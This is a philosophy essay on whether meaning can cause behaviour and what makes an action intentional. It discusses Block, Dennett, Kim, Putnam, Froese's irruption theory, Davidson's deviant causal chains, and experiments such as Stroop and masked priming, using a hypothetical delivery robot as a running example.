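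Block imagines a machine that can hold a conversation for up to an hour. Its programmers work out everything a judge could type first and store one sensible reply to each possibility. They do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply. It would seem as sensible as a person, and the intentional stance would predict its answers as well as it would predict a person's. But the machine only looks up replies, and its programmers did all the thinking.

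One reply is that nobody could build Block's table. Suppose the judge types 25 times and has 10,000 sentences to choose from each time. The table would need 10,000²⁵, or 10¹⁰⁰, entries for the last reply alone, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett makes the general point that a small increase in what a system has to deal with can greatly increase its internal complexity. He infers that the brain must represent things in some compact way that it can extend to new cases. Anything that actually talks sensibly for an hour is therefore not using Block's table, and its conversation is good evidence that its insides are organised in a more interesting way.

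This reply protects the intentional stance as a method, but not Dennett's claim that predictability is all there is to being a believer, because Block needs only a possible machine that is predictable and believes nothing. *Behaviorism and psychologism* instead argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. For example, the machine couldn't tell the judge whether it was raining outside, because the programmers filled in the table beforehand. But a defender of Block could add a camera and an entry for every possible image, which would make the table even larger.

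The better response is to admit that how a system produces its behaviour matters. A delivery robot that ran on such a table would turn upstream at signs saying "Bridge closed" and "No way across today", but because of two unrelated entries. It would have no single state that both signs produced and that it could also use to plan its return journey or warn a customer about a delay. We could still describe its behaviour briefly as what a sensible courier would do, but only because the programmers had used that standard to fill in the table.

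### The thermostat and the simpler explanation

We can say that a thermostat switches off the boiler when it believes that the room has reached the temperature it wants. If this makes the thermostat an agent, agents are everywhere, and we learn very little from being told that a delivery robot is one.

Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal case and denies that there is any "magic moment" at which real representation begins. But he allows it only very thin beliefs. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states don't represent heat or boilers in particular. He then imagines improving it so that it learns to recognise people who are shivering, knows that Winnipeg is cold in December and buys fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. As it becomes more capable, it could do fewer other jobs without changes to its inner organisation, and the content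 of its states becomes more specific.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett offers a stricter test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal might get food by digging, climbing or chasing, and no single mechanism explains all of these, but in each case the animal does what it thinks will get it food. With a thermostat, one mechanism explains every case, so we lose nothing by not mentioning its beliefs. List similarly holds that we shouldn't describe a system as making choices unless this explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

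List groups chess computers with thermostats, because a fixed rule takes each position to the next. Dennett uses them to illustrate the intentional stance. We can predict that the computer won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett seems right, at least about strong programs. List acknowledges in a note that if we have to mention the computer's objective to state the rule, we may not have eliminated the idea of choosing for the sake of a goal.

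The four-line robot is like the thermostat. Its program explains everything it does at signs, and we learn nothing more by saying that it believes the bridge is closed. Another robot might turn back at "Bridge closed", "No way across today", a flooded road and a police officer's raised hand, with no simple mechanism covering all four. Saying that this robot takes the bridge to be impassable explains all four responses together and lets us predict that it will tell the customer to expect a delay. On this view, acting on meaning is enough for intentional agency where talk of meaning explains what a lower-level account would miss, and the robot doesn't also need experiences or a metabolism.

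Dennett reaches this conclusion in the opposite order from Dretske, who starts with the meaning of an inner state and works up to the agent. For Dennett, we first find that we can successfully treat the whole system as an agent, and an inner state then counts as a representation because of its role in regulating the system's behaviour. He can therefore call the robot an agent without first showing that its meanings are original. But a good way of grouping the robot's actions may not identify what causes them. Nozick's Martians could admit that they had missed a pattern and still insist that particles alone turned the wheels.

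## Whether meaning itself can cause behaviour

Nozick's Martians, who insist that particles alone turned the robot's wheels, could say the same about people. The courier turns upstream because she believes that the bridge is closed. But she also turns because nerve impulses make her muscles contract, and those impulses have physical causes of their own. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim asked what this leaves for a belief to do. His exclusion argument, applied to the courier, has five steps:

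1. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The courier's turn is a physical event, so something physical is sufficient to cause it.
3. Her belief is not identical with anything physical.
4. An event doesn't have two separate sufficient causes, except by coincidence, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment.
5. Therefore, her belief doesn't cause the turn.

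Kim thought that beliefs have effects, but that they can do so only if they reduce to something physical. He used the argument against philosophers who accept the third step. *Content and causation* lists the three choices the argument leaves, none of them very attractive: thoughts have no physical effects, they are physical causes under another name, or every action has two complete causes.

A second argument, specific to computers, starts from Jerry Fodor's 1980 claim that mental processes are computations and that computations respond only to the form of symbols, as the four-line robot's program does. John Haugeland described computers as devices in which getting the form right is enough to get the meaning right. A calculator's sums, for example, come out right because its designers matched its rules to arithmetic. If brains work this way too, meaning seems to have no causal role in either.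 Stephen Stich concluded in 1983 that a science of the mind could do without meaning and describe only the symbols' forms. Fodor wanted to keep meaning, and for some years he held that form causes behaviour while meaning corresponds to form. *It Is What You Think* calls this a "pre-established harmony" and objects that the correspondence still has to be explained.

Kim's argument applies to the robot's program as much as to its meanings, since comparing two strings of characters is not a movement of particles either. In Fodor's formality argument, the program does have effects, and only meaning lacks them. A good answer to Kim might therefore leave Fodor's problem unsolved.

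### Which differences change the route

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo answered Kim with the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. The pigeon pecks when it is shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too, so the peck depended on the triangle's being red. Under Yablo's principle of proportionality, a cause should include what the effect depended on and leave out detail that made no difference. *Exclusion Excluded* names him among many philosophers who reject the idea that a sufficient physical cause excludes any other.

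Potter and Mitchell's criterion of multiple realisability applies the same idea to the brain. A neuron fires when enough input reaches it within a short time. The exact timing of each impulse usually doesn't matter, so many different patterns of input have the same result.

Suppose the delivery robot has four units between its camera and its steering. Each unit is either active (1) or inactive (0), and the steering turns the robot upstream if at least three are active. Three patterns realise "bridge closed" and three realise "bridge open". The table takes 1110 as the actual pattern and shows what would have happened if another had occurred instead.

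| Pattern | What it realises | Units changed from 1110 | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | Bridge closed | 0 | Upstream |
| 1101 | Bridge closed | 2 | Upstream |
| 1011 | Bridge closed | 2 | Upstream |
| 1000 | Bridge open | 2 | Straight on |
| 0100 | Bridge open | 2 | Straight on |
| 0010 | Bridge open | 2 | Straight on |

Every swap changes two units, but only a swap between the groups changes the route. Saying that the robot turned because of 1110 implies that it would have driven on without that pattern, but it would also have turned with 1101 or 1011. Saying that it turned because at least three units were active gives the right answer in every row.

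Kim could correctly reply that 1110 was still sufficient for the detour on the day, but the table shows that an effect need not depend on what was sufficient for it. Which cause is proportionate also varies with the effect being explained. The motors might draw a slightly different current for each pattern, and then 1110 itself would be the proportionate cause of the exact current. The two patterns do not compete, because the higher-level one is the better cause of the detour and the lower-level one would be the better cause of the current.

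Potter and Mitchell think this reply also needs physical indeterminacy, because otherwise the lowest level would fix everything that happens. But the swaps would have the same results even if the robot in the table were completely deterministic. Someone who accepts proportionality already denies that fixing an outcome is enough to make something its proportionate cause, so they don't need indeterminacy as well.

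Researchers can investigate whether a real brain has such groups. Grosse-Wentrup, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-cognitive multilevel causal modeling*, compare the groups to temperature. Countless arrangements of fast and slow molecules give a gas the same temperature, and we can use either the temperature or the average energy of the molecules to explain why the gas ignites. They used an algorithm to search recordings from the nematode worm *C. elegans* for groups of neural states that support causal reasoning in the same way. One check is whether adding information about earlier groups improves a prediction of the next group based on the present one. If it does, the grouping has left out something that matters. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a related idea to explain what it takes for a system such as an artificial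 neural network to carry out a particular computation.

None of this shows that meaning causes behaviour. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues use behaviour to decide which groups to look for, so their method would find a group whether or not it was about anything. Similarly, the robot's steering responds to the number of active units, and it would respond the same way if they came to mean something else, as the state of Dennett's coin device did when the device was moved to Panama. Proportionality answers Kim by showing that a higher-level pattern can be a cause, but the pattern may cause the turn because of its shape rather than its meaning.

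### Same form, different content

To separate the shape of a state from its meaning, one has to keep the shape fixed and change the meaning. The best-known attempt is Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment from 1975. Twin Earth is exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound Putnam calls XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody on either planet can tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth and has a double on Twin Earth who matches him molecule for molecule. (Human bodies contain water, so the match can't be perfect, but this doesn't affect the argument.) When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and his double refers to XYZ.

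Both men are thirsty, both think "there's water in that glass", and both reach out. Their thoughts are about different liquids, but their arms make the same movement. The difference in content seems to have made no difference to what they did. *How Does Mind Matter?* states the problem as three claims that are hard to hold together:

- Mental states cause behaviour because of their contents.
- The brain's intrinsic properties do not determine those contents.
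- The brain causes behaviour because of its intrinsic properties.

One response is to reject the second claim, at least for some content. Oscar and his double might share a "narrow" content, such as that the glass holds the drinkable liquid found around here. *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation* (1997) defends this as an intuitive idea, because we seem to be aware of what we are thinking and to keep our thoughts when our surroundings change. Narrow content could cause both arms to move. But it isn't about H₂O or XYZ until we specify which planet the thinker is on, so it is an odd candidate for aboutness. It would also be hard to say how narrow content in the robot differed from the form of the four units.

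*It Is What You Think* keeps the wider kind of content but describes the behaviour differently. Its example is Thrifty Theo, who wants briquettes for his grill but doesn't know what they are made of. He looks up a dealer in the phone book and buys what the local experts call briquettes. In a community that used the word for another fuel, he would want and buy that fuel instead, though his fingers might turn the pages in the same way. The paper argues that the causes of his purchase include the phone book, the dealer and the community's usage as well as his brain, and that his desire for briquettes depends on the same things.

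This explains why we describe actions by their objects, and why a list of finger movements would miss what Theo was doing, but it doesn't show that content made the difference. Suppose someone carries Oscar's sleeping double to Earth. He wakes up wanting what he has always called water, which is XYZ, but he reaches out and gets H₂O. What he gets depends on where he is, not on what his thought is about.

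Money is a more promising comparison. A shop accepts a genuine $20 bill because of how it looks, and a good forgery would buy the same groceries, so being genuine seems to make no difference. *It Is What You Think* reports the philosopher Colin Allen's answer that forgeries work only because most bills are genuine. If none were, shops would stop accepting anything that looked like one. Similarly, a brain state that lacked its usual content might still have its usual effect, but only because other states of that type have the content.

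Allen's point fits Dretske's view that meaning is a structuring cause. On this view, meaning helps explain why a type of state has the effects it has, but the look of the bill is enough to produce the effect on any one occasion. According to the paper itself, this concedes too much. But no experiment on Oscar and his double could show a larger role for meaning, because Putnam stipulated that they are physically the same. If "because of what it means" requires that a change in content alone would change the movement now, content that can differ between physical duplicates fails by definition. If the phrase can also refer to how the state came to control the movement, Twin Earth doesn't settle whether meaning can cause behaviour.

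### Intervening on content

Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, rejects the common view that digital computers manipulate symbols only by their form. He relies on the interventionist theory of causation, on which one factor is relevant to another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. Changing what the robot's inner state represents from "bridge closed" to "bridge open" would make it drive straight on, so by this standard content matters to what the robot does.

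A critic will object that changing the content also changed the form, from three active units to one, and that only the form mattered. The interventionist can answer that it is impossible to change the content while holding the form fixed. Nobody can raise the temperature of a gas while keeping the energy of every molecule the same, yet we don't conclude that temperature never ignites anything. If a property depends on a physical basis, a test of its effects has to let that basis change too.

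This is a good answer to Kim, but it works less well for content. A gas's molecular motions determine its temperature, but if Putnam is right, two brains with exactly the same cells can have thoughts about different liquids. We can therefore vary content while keeping the form inside the head fixed, and the movement stays the same. The comparison with temperature holds only if we count the surroundings and history that give a state its content as part of its physical basis. Rescorla's conclusion therefore depends on which changes count as fair interventions, and interventionists disagree about this.

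In *Mind Causality*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2021) argues that intervention tests are not enough to establish causation. A mental event always comes with a brain event, so an intervention could make it look as if the mental event caused the brain event. Rolls adds that a cause must come before its effect and be at the same level of explanation. In his view, one thought can cause another, and one pattern of neural firing can cause another, but a thought can't make neurons fire. He also warns that explanations in terms of thoughts can be wrong. For example, researchers showed a split-brain patient's non-dominant hemisphere a picture of a house on fire. The patient chose the other house and explained the choice by saying that it had some extras.

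Rolls uses this case to argue that the brain level is sometimes more accurate. But the picture of the fire presumably affected the choice because it showed a fire, which suggests that content did play a part in the choice and the patient named the wrong content.

In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir accept that computation is insensitive to content but deny that content is therefore irrelevant. They start from the fact that one physical device can carry out more than one computation. For example, a device might have two inputs and one output, each at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we read low as 0 and anything above it as 1, the device computes OR, because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. If we read high as 1 and anything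 below it as 0, it computes AND.

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir connects a device of this sort to two sensors and an arm in different ways. In one arrangement, the arm moves if either sensor detects something, and we explain the movement by saying that the device computes OR. In another, the arm moves only if both sensors detect something, and we explain the movement by saying that the device computes AND. His opponent, Frances Egan, regards content as a gloss that researchers add to a computational theory. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she takes his point to be that if content settles which function a device computes, and content is only a gloss, then the description of the computation is partly a gloss too. Heemskerk (2025) also argues against Egan in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, holding that some explanations in neuroscience depend on what a state represents.

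The example shows that we can't tell from the physics of the device alone which computation explains the arm's movement. But the two arrangements also differ in their wiring, which is physical too, so someone who thinks meaning has no causal role can say that the wiring made the difference. To attribute the difference to meaning, Harbecke and Shagrir need the connections to the sensors and the arm to be part of what gives the device's states their content. That is true on many theories of content, but the example doesn't establish it.

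### A symbol's meaning as the action it leads to

The computer scientist Russ Abbott rejects the assumption, shared by all these arguments, that meaning and symbol processing are different things. In *Meaning, Autonomy, Symbolic Causality, and Free Will* (2018), he defines the meaning of a symbol as the physical actions an agent takes when it encounters the symbol. A red traffic light doesn't push a car the way one billiard ball pushes another. The driver stops only because the driver determines the response to the light, which Abbott calls autonomous causality.

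On this definition, even the four-line robot acts on meaning, because to that robot "Bridge closed" means deleting a link and turning upstream. The formality argument then excludes no program, since any program that responds to a symbol's form gives the symbol a meaning by doing so.

Abbott is right that a symbol, such as a painted metal sign, gets its effect from the system that responds to it. But his definition, like Mitchell's claim that a pattern's meaning is its effects, prevents meaning from explaining the response. The definition also treats meanings that seem the same as different. A courier turns upstream at the sign and a tourist goes home for lunch, although both understand it. Abbott could say that the meaning is everything an agent would do with the symbol in any situation, given its other goals. That fits the courier and the tourist better, but it still implies that nobody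 can misread the sign.

### Making room with indeterminacy

Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist in the enactive tradition, accepts that meaning cannot affect behaviour in a completely deterministic world, and concludes that living things are not completely deterministic. Froese and Taguchi (2019) make this argument against their fellow enactivists in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*. They argue that if the laws of physics fix everything an organism does, its concern for its own survival makes no difference to its behaviour, even if its life depends on that behaviour.

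Froese and Taguchi distinguish three strategies for fitting the mind into nature. The first, nature++, adds representations to the physical story. The second, nature==, identifies the mind with the joint activity of brain, body and world. They prefer the third, nature−−, which drops the assumption that an objective description of a living thing could ever be complete. In the published reviews of *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, they predict that if an animal has to go through one of two identical slits in a wall, nobody will be able to tell in advance which it will choose on each trial, however simple the animal and however much is known about it.

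Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, turn the idea into a test for theories, the Participation Criterion. It requires that behaviour directed at an end be, in principle, measurably different from behaviour that is not. The difference also can't lie in a bodily process that already has a full explanation of its own, since the end would then be superfluous.

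Froese and colleagues apply this demanding test to the "autogen", a model by the biologist Terrence Deacon. It consists of two chemical processes, one that speeds up reactions and one that builds a shell. Each stops the other from running down. Deacon and his colleagues regard the autogen as directed at preserving itself. Froese and colleagues object that chemistry specifies everything it does, so calling it end-directed adds nothing.

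Their own proposal, irruption theory, has three axioms:

1. An agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the material basis of its behaviour.
2. Nobody can measure how they do so.
3. The material basis of its behaviour does not completely determine what the agent does.

The effect of a motivation then looks like noise from the outside. Froese and colleagues call such effects irruptions. They suggest that the body amplifies small irruptions into larger fluctuations, which its organisation then turns into suitable behaviour. *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* acknowledges that the axioms come close to libertarian views of free will, which hold that earlier events do not determine free choices.

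The theory predicts that behaviour or brain activity becomes less predictable when meaning has an effect. Researchers could measure this as a rise in entropy rate, the average uncertainty about each new step given the steps before it. For example, if someone can predict an animal's next turn, left or right, with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain per turn. If accuracy falls to 80% when the animal starts to act for a purpose, the figure rises to 0.72 bits. Froese and colleagues describe their proposals about entropy as speculative, and accept that such a rise would be hard to separate from everything else going on in an organism.

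### Whether randomness is control

Suppose an engineer makes the delivery robot choose its route at every junction with a quantum random-number generator. The robot becomes less predictable, and on some interpretations of quantum physics nothing in its earlier state explains its choices. It would show the rise in entropy rate that irruption theory predicts. But it would ignore the sign half the time, and we would not say that it had begun to act on what the sign means.

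A reviewer put a similar case to Froese and Taguchi, who agreed that it shows indeterminacy is not sufficient for meaning but still hold that it is necessary. The reviewer also imagined an agent that can't avoid acting as it does but understands why it acts. Froese and Taguchi replied that such an agent would not be acting at all, any more than a swimmer acts when the waves carry her along. This reply is unconvincing because the waves move the swimmer whatever she believes, whereas the courier would have gone straight on if she had believed that the bridge was open. That difference remains even if her belief made the turn inevitable.

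A deeper difficulty is that irruption theory seems to let meaning affect behaviour without it mattering which meaning a state has. The courier's belief that the bridge is closed should make her turn upstream, and a belief that it is open should make her ride on. In irruption theory, each belief contributes noise, and the organisation of her body turns the noise into suitable behaviour. Froese and colleagues say that an agent's striving can't directly control the difference it makes. If so, her body's organisation explains why she turned upstream instead of riding on, but they had objected to other theories for giving the body's organisation this role.

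The theory also needs an account of how irruptions fit with physics. If they follow the probabilities given by quantum theory, a physicist can account for the noise without mentioning motivation. If they change those probabilities, quantum theory gives wrong predictions for living things, and there is no independent evidence that it does. A brain might become noisier during purposeful action because its neurons are closer to their thresholds, but that would be an ordinary bodily explanation, which the Participation Criterion rules out. Mitchell's use of randomness avoids this problem. In a passage that Froese and colleagues quote, he says that random variability can jostle a neural network out of its habits and into new states, but not that it determines what the animal does.

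### Reducing meaning and eliminating it

Froese and colleagues think that any theory that identifies the role of an end with a particular bodily process is "one step away from eliminativism". They worry that the process would leave nothing for the end to cause. But reducing something is different from eliminating it. When physicists identified the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its molecules, they helped explain how heat melts ice, and heat remained a cause of melting. Chemists eliminated phlogiston, by contrast, because they found that burning things do not release any such substance.

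If the courier's belief is a physical state, then her belief does whatever that state does. Kim recommended this solution, and it makes indeterminacy unnecessary. The worry still has some force, because a belief can be mistaken and a physical constraint can't. Anyone who reduces meaning has to explain what in the physical world makes a state wrong, as Dretske and Millikan try to do by appealing to the state's history. A reduction that left this out would not be an account of meaning. But if the explanation refers to history or surroundings, the state's meaning depends partly on things outside the head, and the problem of Twin Earth returns.

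### Which results would count

The table suggests an experiment that could count against the claim that the higher-level pattern causes the turn. Researchers could swap one "bridge closed" pattern for another. If the route changed, the details would matter, and the group of patterns would not be the cause. Researchers can run such tests on language models by altering their internal states. A result that supported the higher-level pattern would answer Kim more than Fodor, because it would show that the pattern matters but not why.

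Evidence that meaning causes behaviour would have to come from cases where content and form do not change together, as when the animal's tone stopped signalling reward and began to signal punishment. Suppose researchers changed what a sign indicated in this way and then trained a robot further. If the robot's response changed, the training would have tracked what the sign indicated and not only its shape, which would favour meaning as a structuring cause. If the response still depended on the sign's shape however often it led the robot wrong, the formality argument would look right about that robot. Neither result would satisfy someone who requires meaning to make a difference at the moment the robot turns.

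A useful test of irruption theory would compare two tasks that demand the same effort and movement but differ in whether the animal is acting for an end. If unpredictability rose only in the purposeful task, and better recordings failed to explain the rise, the result would support the theory. It could not prove the theory, because later recordings might reveal the cause. A physiological model that predicted purposeful choices without any extra uncertainty would count strongly against it. So would good independent evidence that an ordinary digital robot acts on meaning, since its processors can give exactly the same output whenever they start from the same state with the same input.

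## Why behaviour caused by meaning can still fail to be intentional

Even if meaning causes behaviour, the behaviour may not be intentional. In Davidson's 1973 example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be free of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would free him. The thought so unnerves him that his hand goes slack and the man falls. His belief and desire caused exactly the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he never chose to let go and he didn't do it intentionally.

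The example is awkward for Davidson's own theory. He had argued in 1963 that people act for a reason when a belief and a desire both make sense of what they do and cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* says causal theories of this kind are possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action, and the climber's case seems to fit them. Philosophers call his case a deviant causal chain. Markus Schlosser, who has proposed a solution, finds the same structure in the hardest examples. A mental state that gives someone a reason to act causes an intermediate state, such as severe nervousness, which then causes the movement that would have carried out the action.

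### Does the climber's thought work through its meaning?

A defender of the claim that acting on meaning is enough might say, as Schlosser argued in 2007, that meaning plays no role in the second half of this chain. Schlosser's argument was that nervousness has no content, so it can't move the hand because of any content, and the climber's reasons don't explain why his hand opened rather than doing something else.

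Torbjörn Tännsjö objected that ordinary actions also have parts without content. When someone kicks a ball, the leg makes many small movements that are not part of the content of the wish to kick it. Di Nucci's more damaging objection, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, is that the content of the climber's thought kept playing a causal role. He grew nervous because he was thinking about dropping a man. If he had been thinking about a drink after the climb, he would have stayed calm and kept his grip. Nervousness also tends to make people lose their grip.

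Di Nucci seems right about this. Without that content, the climber would have held on instead of letting go. He was frightened by what the thought was about, not by some accompanying feature. The case therefore passes the rough test for the strong sense of acting on meaning.

The delivery robot could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose that training has made its state C indicate closed bridges, and that C starts a long search for another route. The search overheats a circuit, the steering fails, and the wheels swing upstream, which happens to be the right direction. C started the search because of what it indicates, so Dretske could say that meaning helps to explain the turn, even though the robot turned because it broke down.

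### Words that people are trying to ignore

The climber is hypothetical, but psychologists have measured effects of meaning that people don't intend. In 1935 the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked 100 students to name the ink colours of 100 solid squares, which took them 63 seconds on average. They took 110 seconds when the squares were replaced by the names of other colours, such as the word "red" in green ink. Each conflicting word slowed the students by almost half a second, even though they were trying to ignore the words.

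This interference could come from any string of letters, so George Klein varied the words in 1964. Nonsense syllables slowed people only a little. Words that suggest a colour, such as "grass", slowed them more, and the names of the colours in the task slowed them most. The interference therefore depends partly on meaning. It also replicates reliably. In 2016, Many Labs 3 repeated ten known effects with more than 3,000 people and found the Stroop effect clearly, while several of the others did not replicate.

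Masked priming gives a smaller effect. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (1998) had people press one key if a number was larger than five and another if it was smaller. Before each number, another appeared for 43 milliseconds, between strings of random letters that kept people from noticing it. People responded about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of five. Brain recordings showed that the hidden number had already begun to prepare one hand to press.

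Researchers then disagreed about whether the hidden number worked through its meaning or its shape. People in the 1998 experiment had seen the same numbers openly and responded to them many times, so the shape of a 9 might have come to trigger a response with one hand directly. Richard Abrams and Anthony Greenwald found in 2000 that after people had repeatedly classed "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, a hidden "smile" acted as an unpleasant word, presumably because it combines parts of the other two. But Lionel Naccache and Dehaene reported in 2001 that hidden numbers had an effect even when people had never responded to them. A 2009 meta-analysis by Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues found that priming was stronger where practised responses could contribute, but that it also occurred where they couldn't fully explain it.

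Sascha Meyen and colleagues argued in 2022 that many well-known experiments of this type had not shown that people were unaware of the hidden stimulus. This criticism matters less for intentional action than for theories of consciousness, because nobody in Dehaene's experiment was trying to respond to the hidden number, whether or not they glimpsed it.

Priming between visible words is well established too. People recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor", and the Semantic Priming Project measured this effect in 768 people in 2013. Social priming is less well established. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues reported that students took about a second longer to walk down a corridor after working with words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found no such difference. In a second experiment, people walked more slowly only when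 the experimenters expected them to. Failures like this are a reason to doubt that a few words can change how someone walks, but not that a word can delay a key press by a few milliseconds.

In the Stroop and priming experiments, the students meant to name the colours and Dehaene's participants meant to press the keys. Meaning affected how long they took, but nobody intended the delay. Meaning can therefore affect behaviour without that effect being something the person does intentionally. None of these experiments shows meaning producing a whole unintended action.

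### Using whatever is on the table

Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes come closer to that. The French neurologist François Lhermitte described them in 1983 and called what they did utilisation behaviour. If he put a glass and a jug of water in front of such a patient, the patient would pour the water and drink it. One who was already wearing spectacles would put a second pair on over the first. The patients respond to what an object is for and handle it with normal skill.

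This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the Stroop effect because it comes from small numbers of patients. Lhermitte's patients may also have been doing what they thought he wanted. If a doctor silently puts a jug in front of you, you might reasonably think he wants you to use it, and some of the patients said afterwards that they had thought so. Tim Shallice and colleagues (1989) therefore watched one patient during other tasks and saw him use nearby objects that nobody had drawn to his attention. When Ennio De Renzi and colleagues looked for the behaviour in a larger group in 1996, they found it was rare. The behaviour is real, but a few unusual cases can't support a general theory of action.

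Healthy people do something similar when their minds wander. Amaya's *The Argument from Slips* discusses cases in which competent agents fail to act as they intended. Suppose the courier means to ride home after work but turns into the depot out of habit. She signals, brakes and steers round a pothole on the way in. She controls her movements much better than the climber does, but she didn't mean to go to the depot.

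In *When the Same Action Is Not the Same Act*, Baars compares a real slip of the tongue with a deliberate imitation of it. The two may sound identical, but only a speaker who really slipped is likely to be surprised. So what makes the imitation intentional must lie in how the speaker produces the sounds.

### Acting for a reason and saying what it is

Davidson thought that a reason must justify an action as well as cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. He wants a haircut and would also like a bottle of cream soda, which Gus sells. Both desires justify the trip, but he goes for the haircut, and Davidson argued that only causation can explain this difference between the two desires.

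His condition deals well with the Stroop effect, because the students had no reason to hesitate. It doesn't deal with the climber, whose reason both justifies letting go and causes it. Brewer says that in the climber's case, it makes no causal difference that the belief and desire are a reason for letting go. This describes the problem accurately but doesn't explain how being a reason could make a causal difference. Davidson himself doubted that anyone could define the right kind of causation.

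Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump water, and he pumps the water to poison the people in a house. If he didn't know he was pumping water, he wouldn't be doing it intentionally. On her view, he knows what he is doing without having to observe it, and this knowledge helps make the action what it is.

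This gives the right result for the climber, who could only say that his hand had slipped. The question also fails for the courier at the depot, who would say "I wasn't thinking". But people's answers are not always reliable. Lhermitte's patients gave sensible reasons for using the objects, and the split-brain patient who said he chose a house because it "had some extras" was wrong about why he chose it. Biggs (2018), in *Non-human intention and meaning-making*, notes that people sometimes say "I meant to do that" to save face, and that saying so doesn't make it true.

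The feeling of having acted is also an unreliable test of whether a movement was intentional. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* (Bonicalzi and Haggard, 2019) reviews cases in which the feeling does not match the movement. Surgeons who stimulate one part of a patient's motor system can produce an urge to move without any movement, or a movement that the patient accepts as their own. When they stimulate the primary motor cortex, patients may feel that someone else imposed the movement. People with Tourette's syndrome often experience their tics as unwilled, although the tics involve brain areas that normally produce voluntary actions.

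Anscombe could fairly reply that she was concerned with what agents know, not with what they say or feel. But to decide whether the patient with the jug really knows why he is pouring, we need to know how his reason is related to his movements, and we can't learn that from her question.

### Guidance while the movement happens

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person is guiding it as it happens, and that philosophers had been wrong to focus on what came before the movement. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready and able to intervene.

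The climber isn't guiding his hand. If the other man found a foothold and shouted to him to hold on, the climber's hand would still slip. Guidance also explains another of Davidson's examples, in which a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise starts a stampede of wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man fired the gun intentionally but didn't kill his enemy intentionally, because he had no control over the pigs.

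The utilisation patient is a harder case. His hand adjusts to the weight of the jug and he stops pouring when the glass is full, so something is guiding the movement. Frankfurt distinguishes guidance by a person from guidance by a mechanism inside the person. When our pupils widen in dim light, for example, the adjustment serves a purpose, but we don't guide it. Frankfurt's distinction doesn't settle whether the guidance of the patient's hand counts as his own or only as that of a mechanism inside him.

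Philosophers also disagree about whether guidance needs content. Alfred Mele argues that the coasting driver can be satisfied with his speed only if he has some desire or intention about how the car moves. Di Nucci replies that the driver may intend only to get home, which coasting does not prevent. This is a good argument against requiring a separate intention for every part of an action, but a weaker one for leaving out psychological states, because the driver's intention to get home still determines when he should brake.

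### Matching the plan

John Bishop and others hold that a movement is intentional only if it is sensitive to what the agent is trying to do. If the rope had been sticky, a climber dropping the man on purpose would have opened his hand wider or shaken the rope off. If he had found that a safety latch also held the rope, he would have undone the latch. The unnerved climber would have done neither.

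This suggests an answer to Di Nucci. Suppose the climber could drop the man in any of three ways, and we vary which one he has in mind.

| What the climber thinks would drop the man | What he does on purpose | What he does if the thought unnerves him |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening his grip | Opens his hand | His hand goes slack |
| Pressing a catch on his harness | Presses the catch | His hand goes slack |
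| Cutting the rope | Reaches for his knife | His hand goes slack |

When he acts on purpose, his movement changes to fit the thought. When he acts from fear, only how alarming the thought is affects his hand, so it goes slack with all three thoughts. That happens to match the movement he had in mind only in the first row. The content of the thought matters in both columns, as Di Nucci says, but it determines which movement occurs only when he acts on purpose.

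The table also provides a reply to Tännsjö. A nerve impulse in the leg has no content about a ball, but it transmits the difference between a hard kick and a gentle one. An intermediate step without content does not make behaviour unintentional if it preserves the differences that matter to the plan.

A brain–computer interface could carry out an action that exactly matches one of a person's thoughts but that the person has not decided to take. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* (Mehta, 2025) discusses Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's brain implant, who is paralysed and plays computer chess by imagining the cursor moving. His intention to make a move leads him to imagine the cursor movement, which the implant turns into a command. But a player may imagine several moves before choosing one, and the device might carry out a move he was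 only considering. Mehta argues that such a move could be voluntary but unintentional.

Mele and Paul Moser add that the result must come about roughly as the agent planned. The man with the gun planned to kill with a bullet, not with pigs. Di Nucci objects that we can always invent a new accident to fit a more detailed plan. If the plan was to hit the victim in the chest, the bullet could strike a bulletproof vest and knock her onto a knife. If we keep adding detail to the plan to exclude such accidents, it becomes a plan that nobody has.

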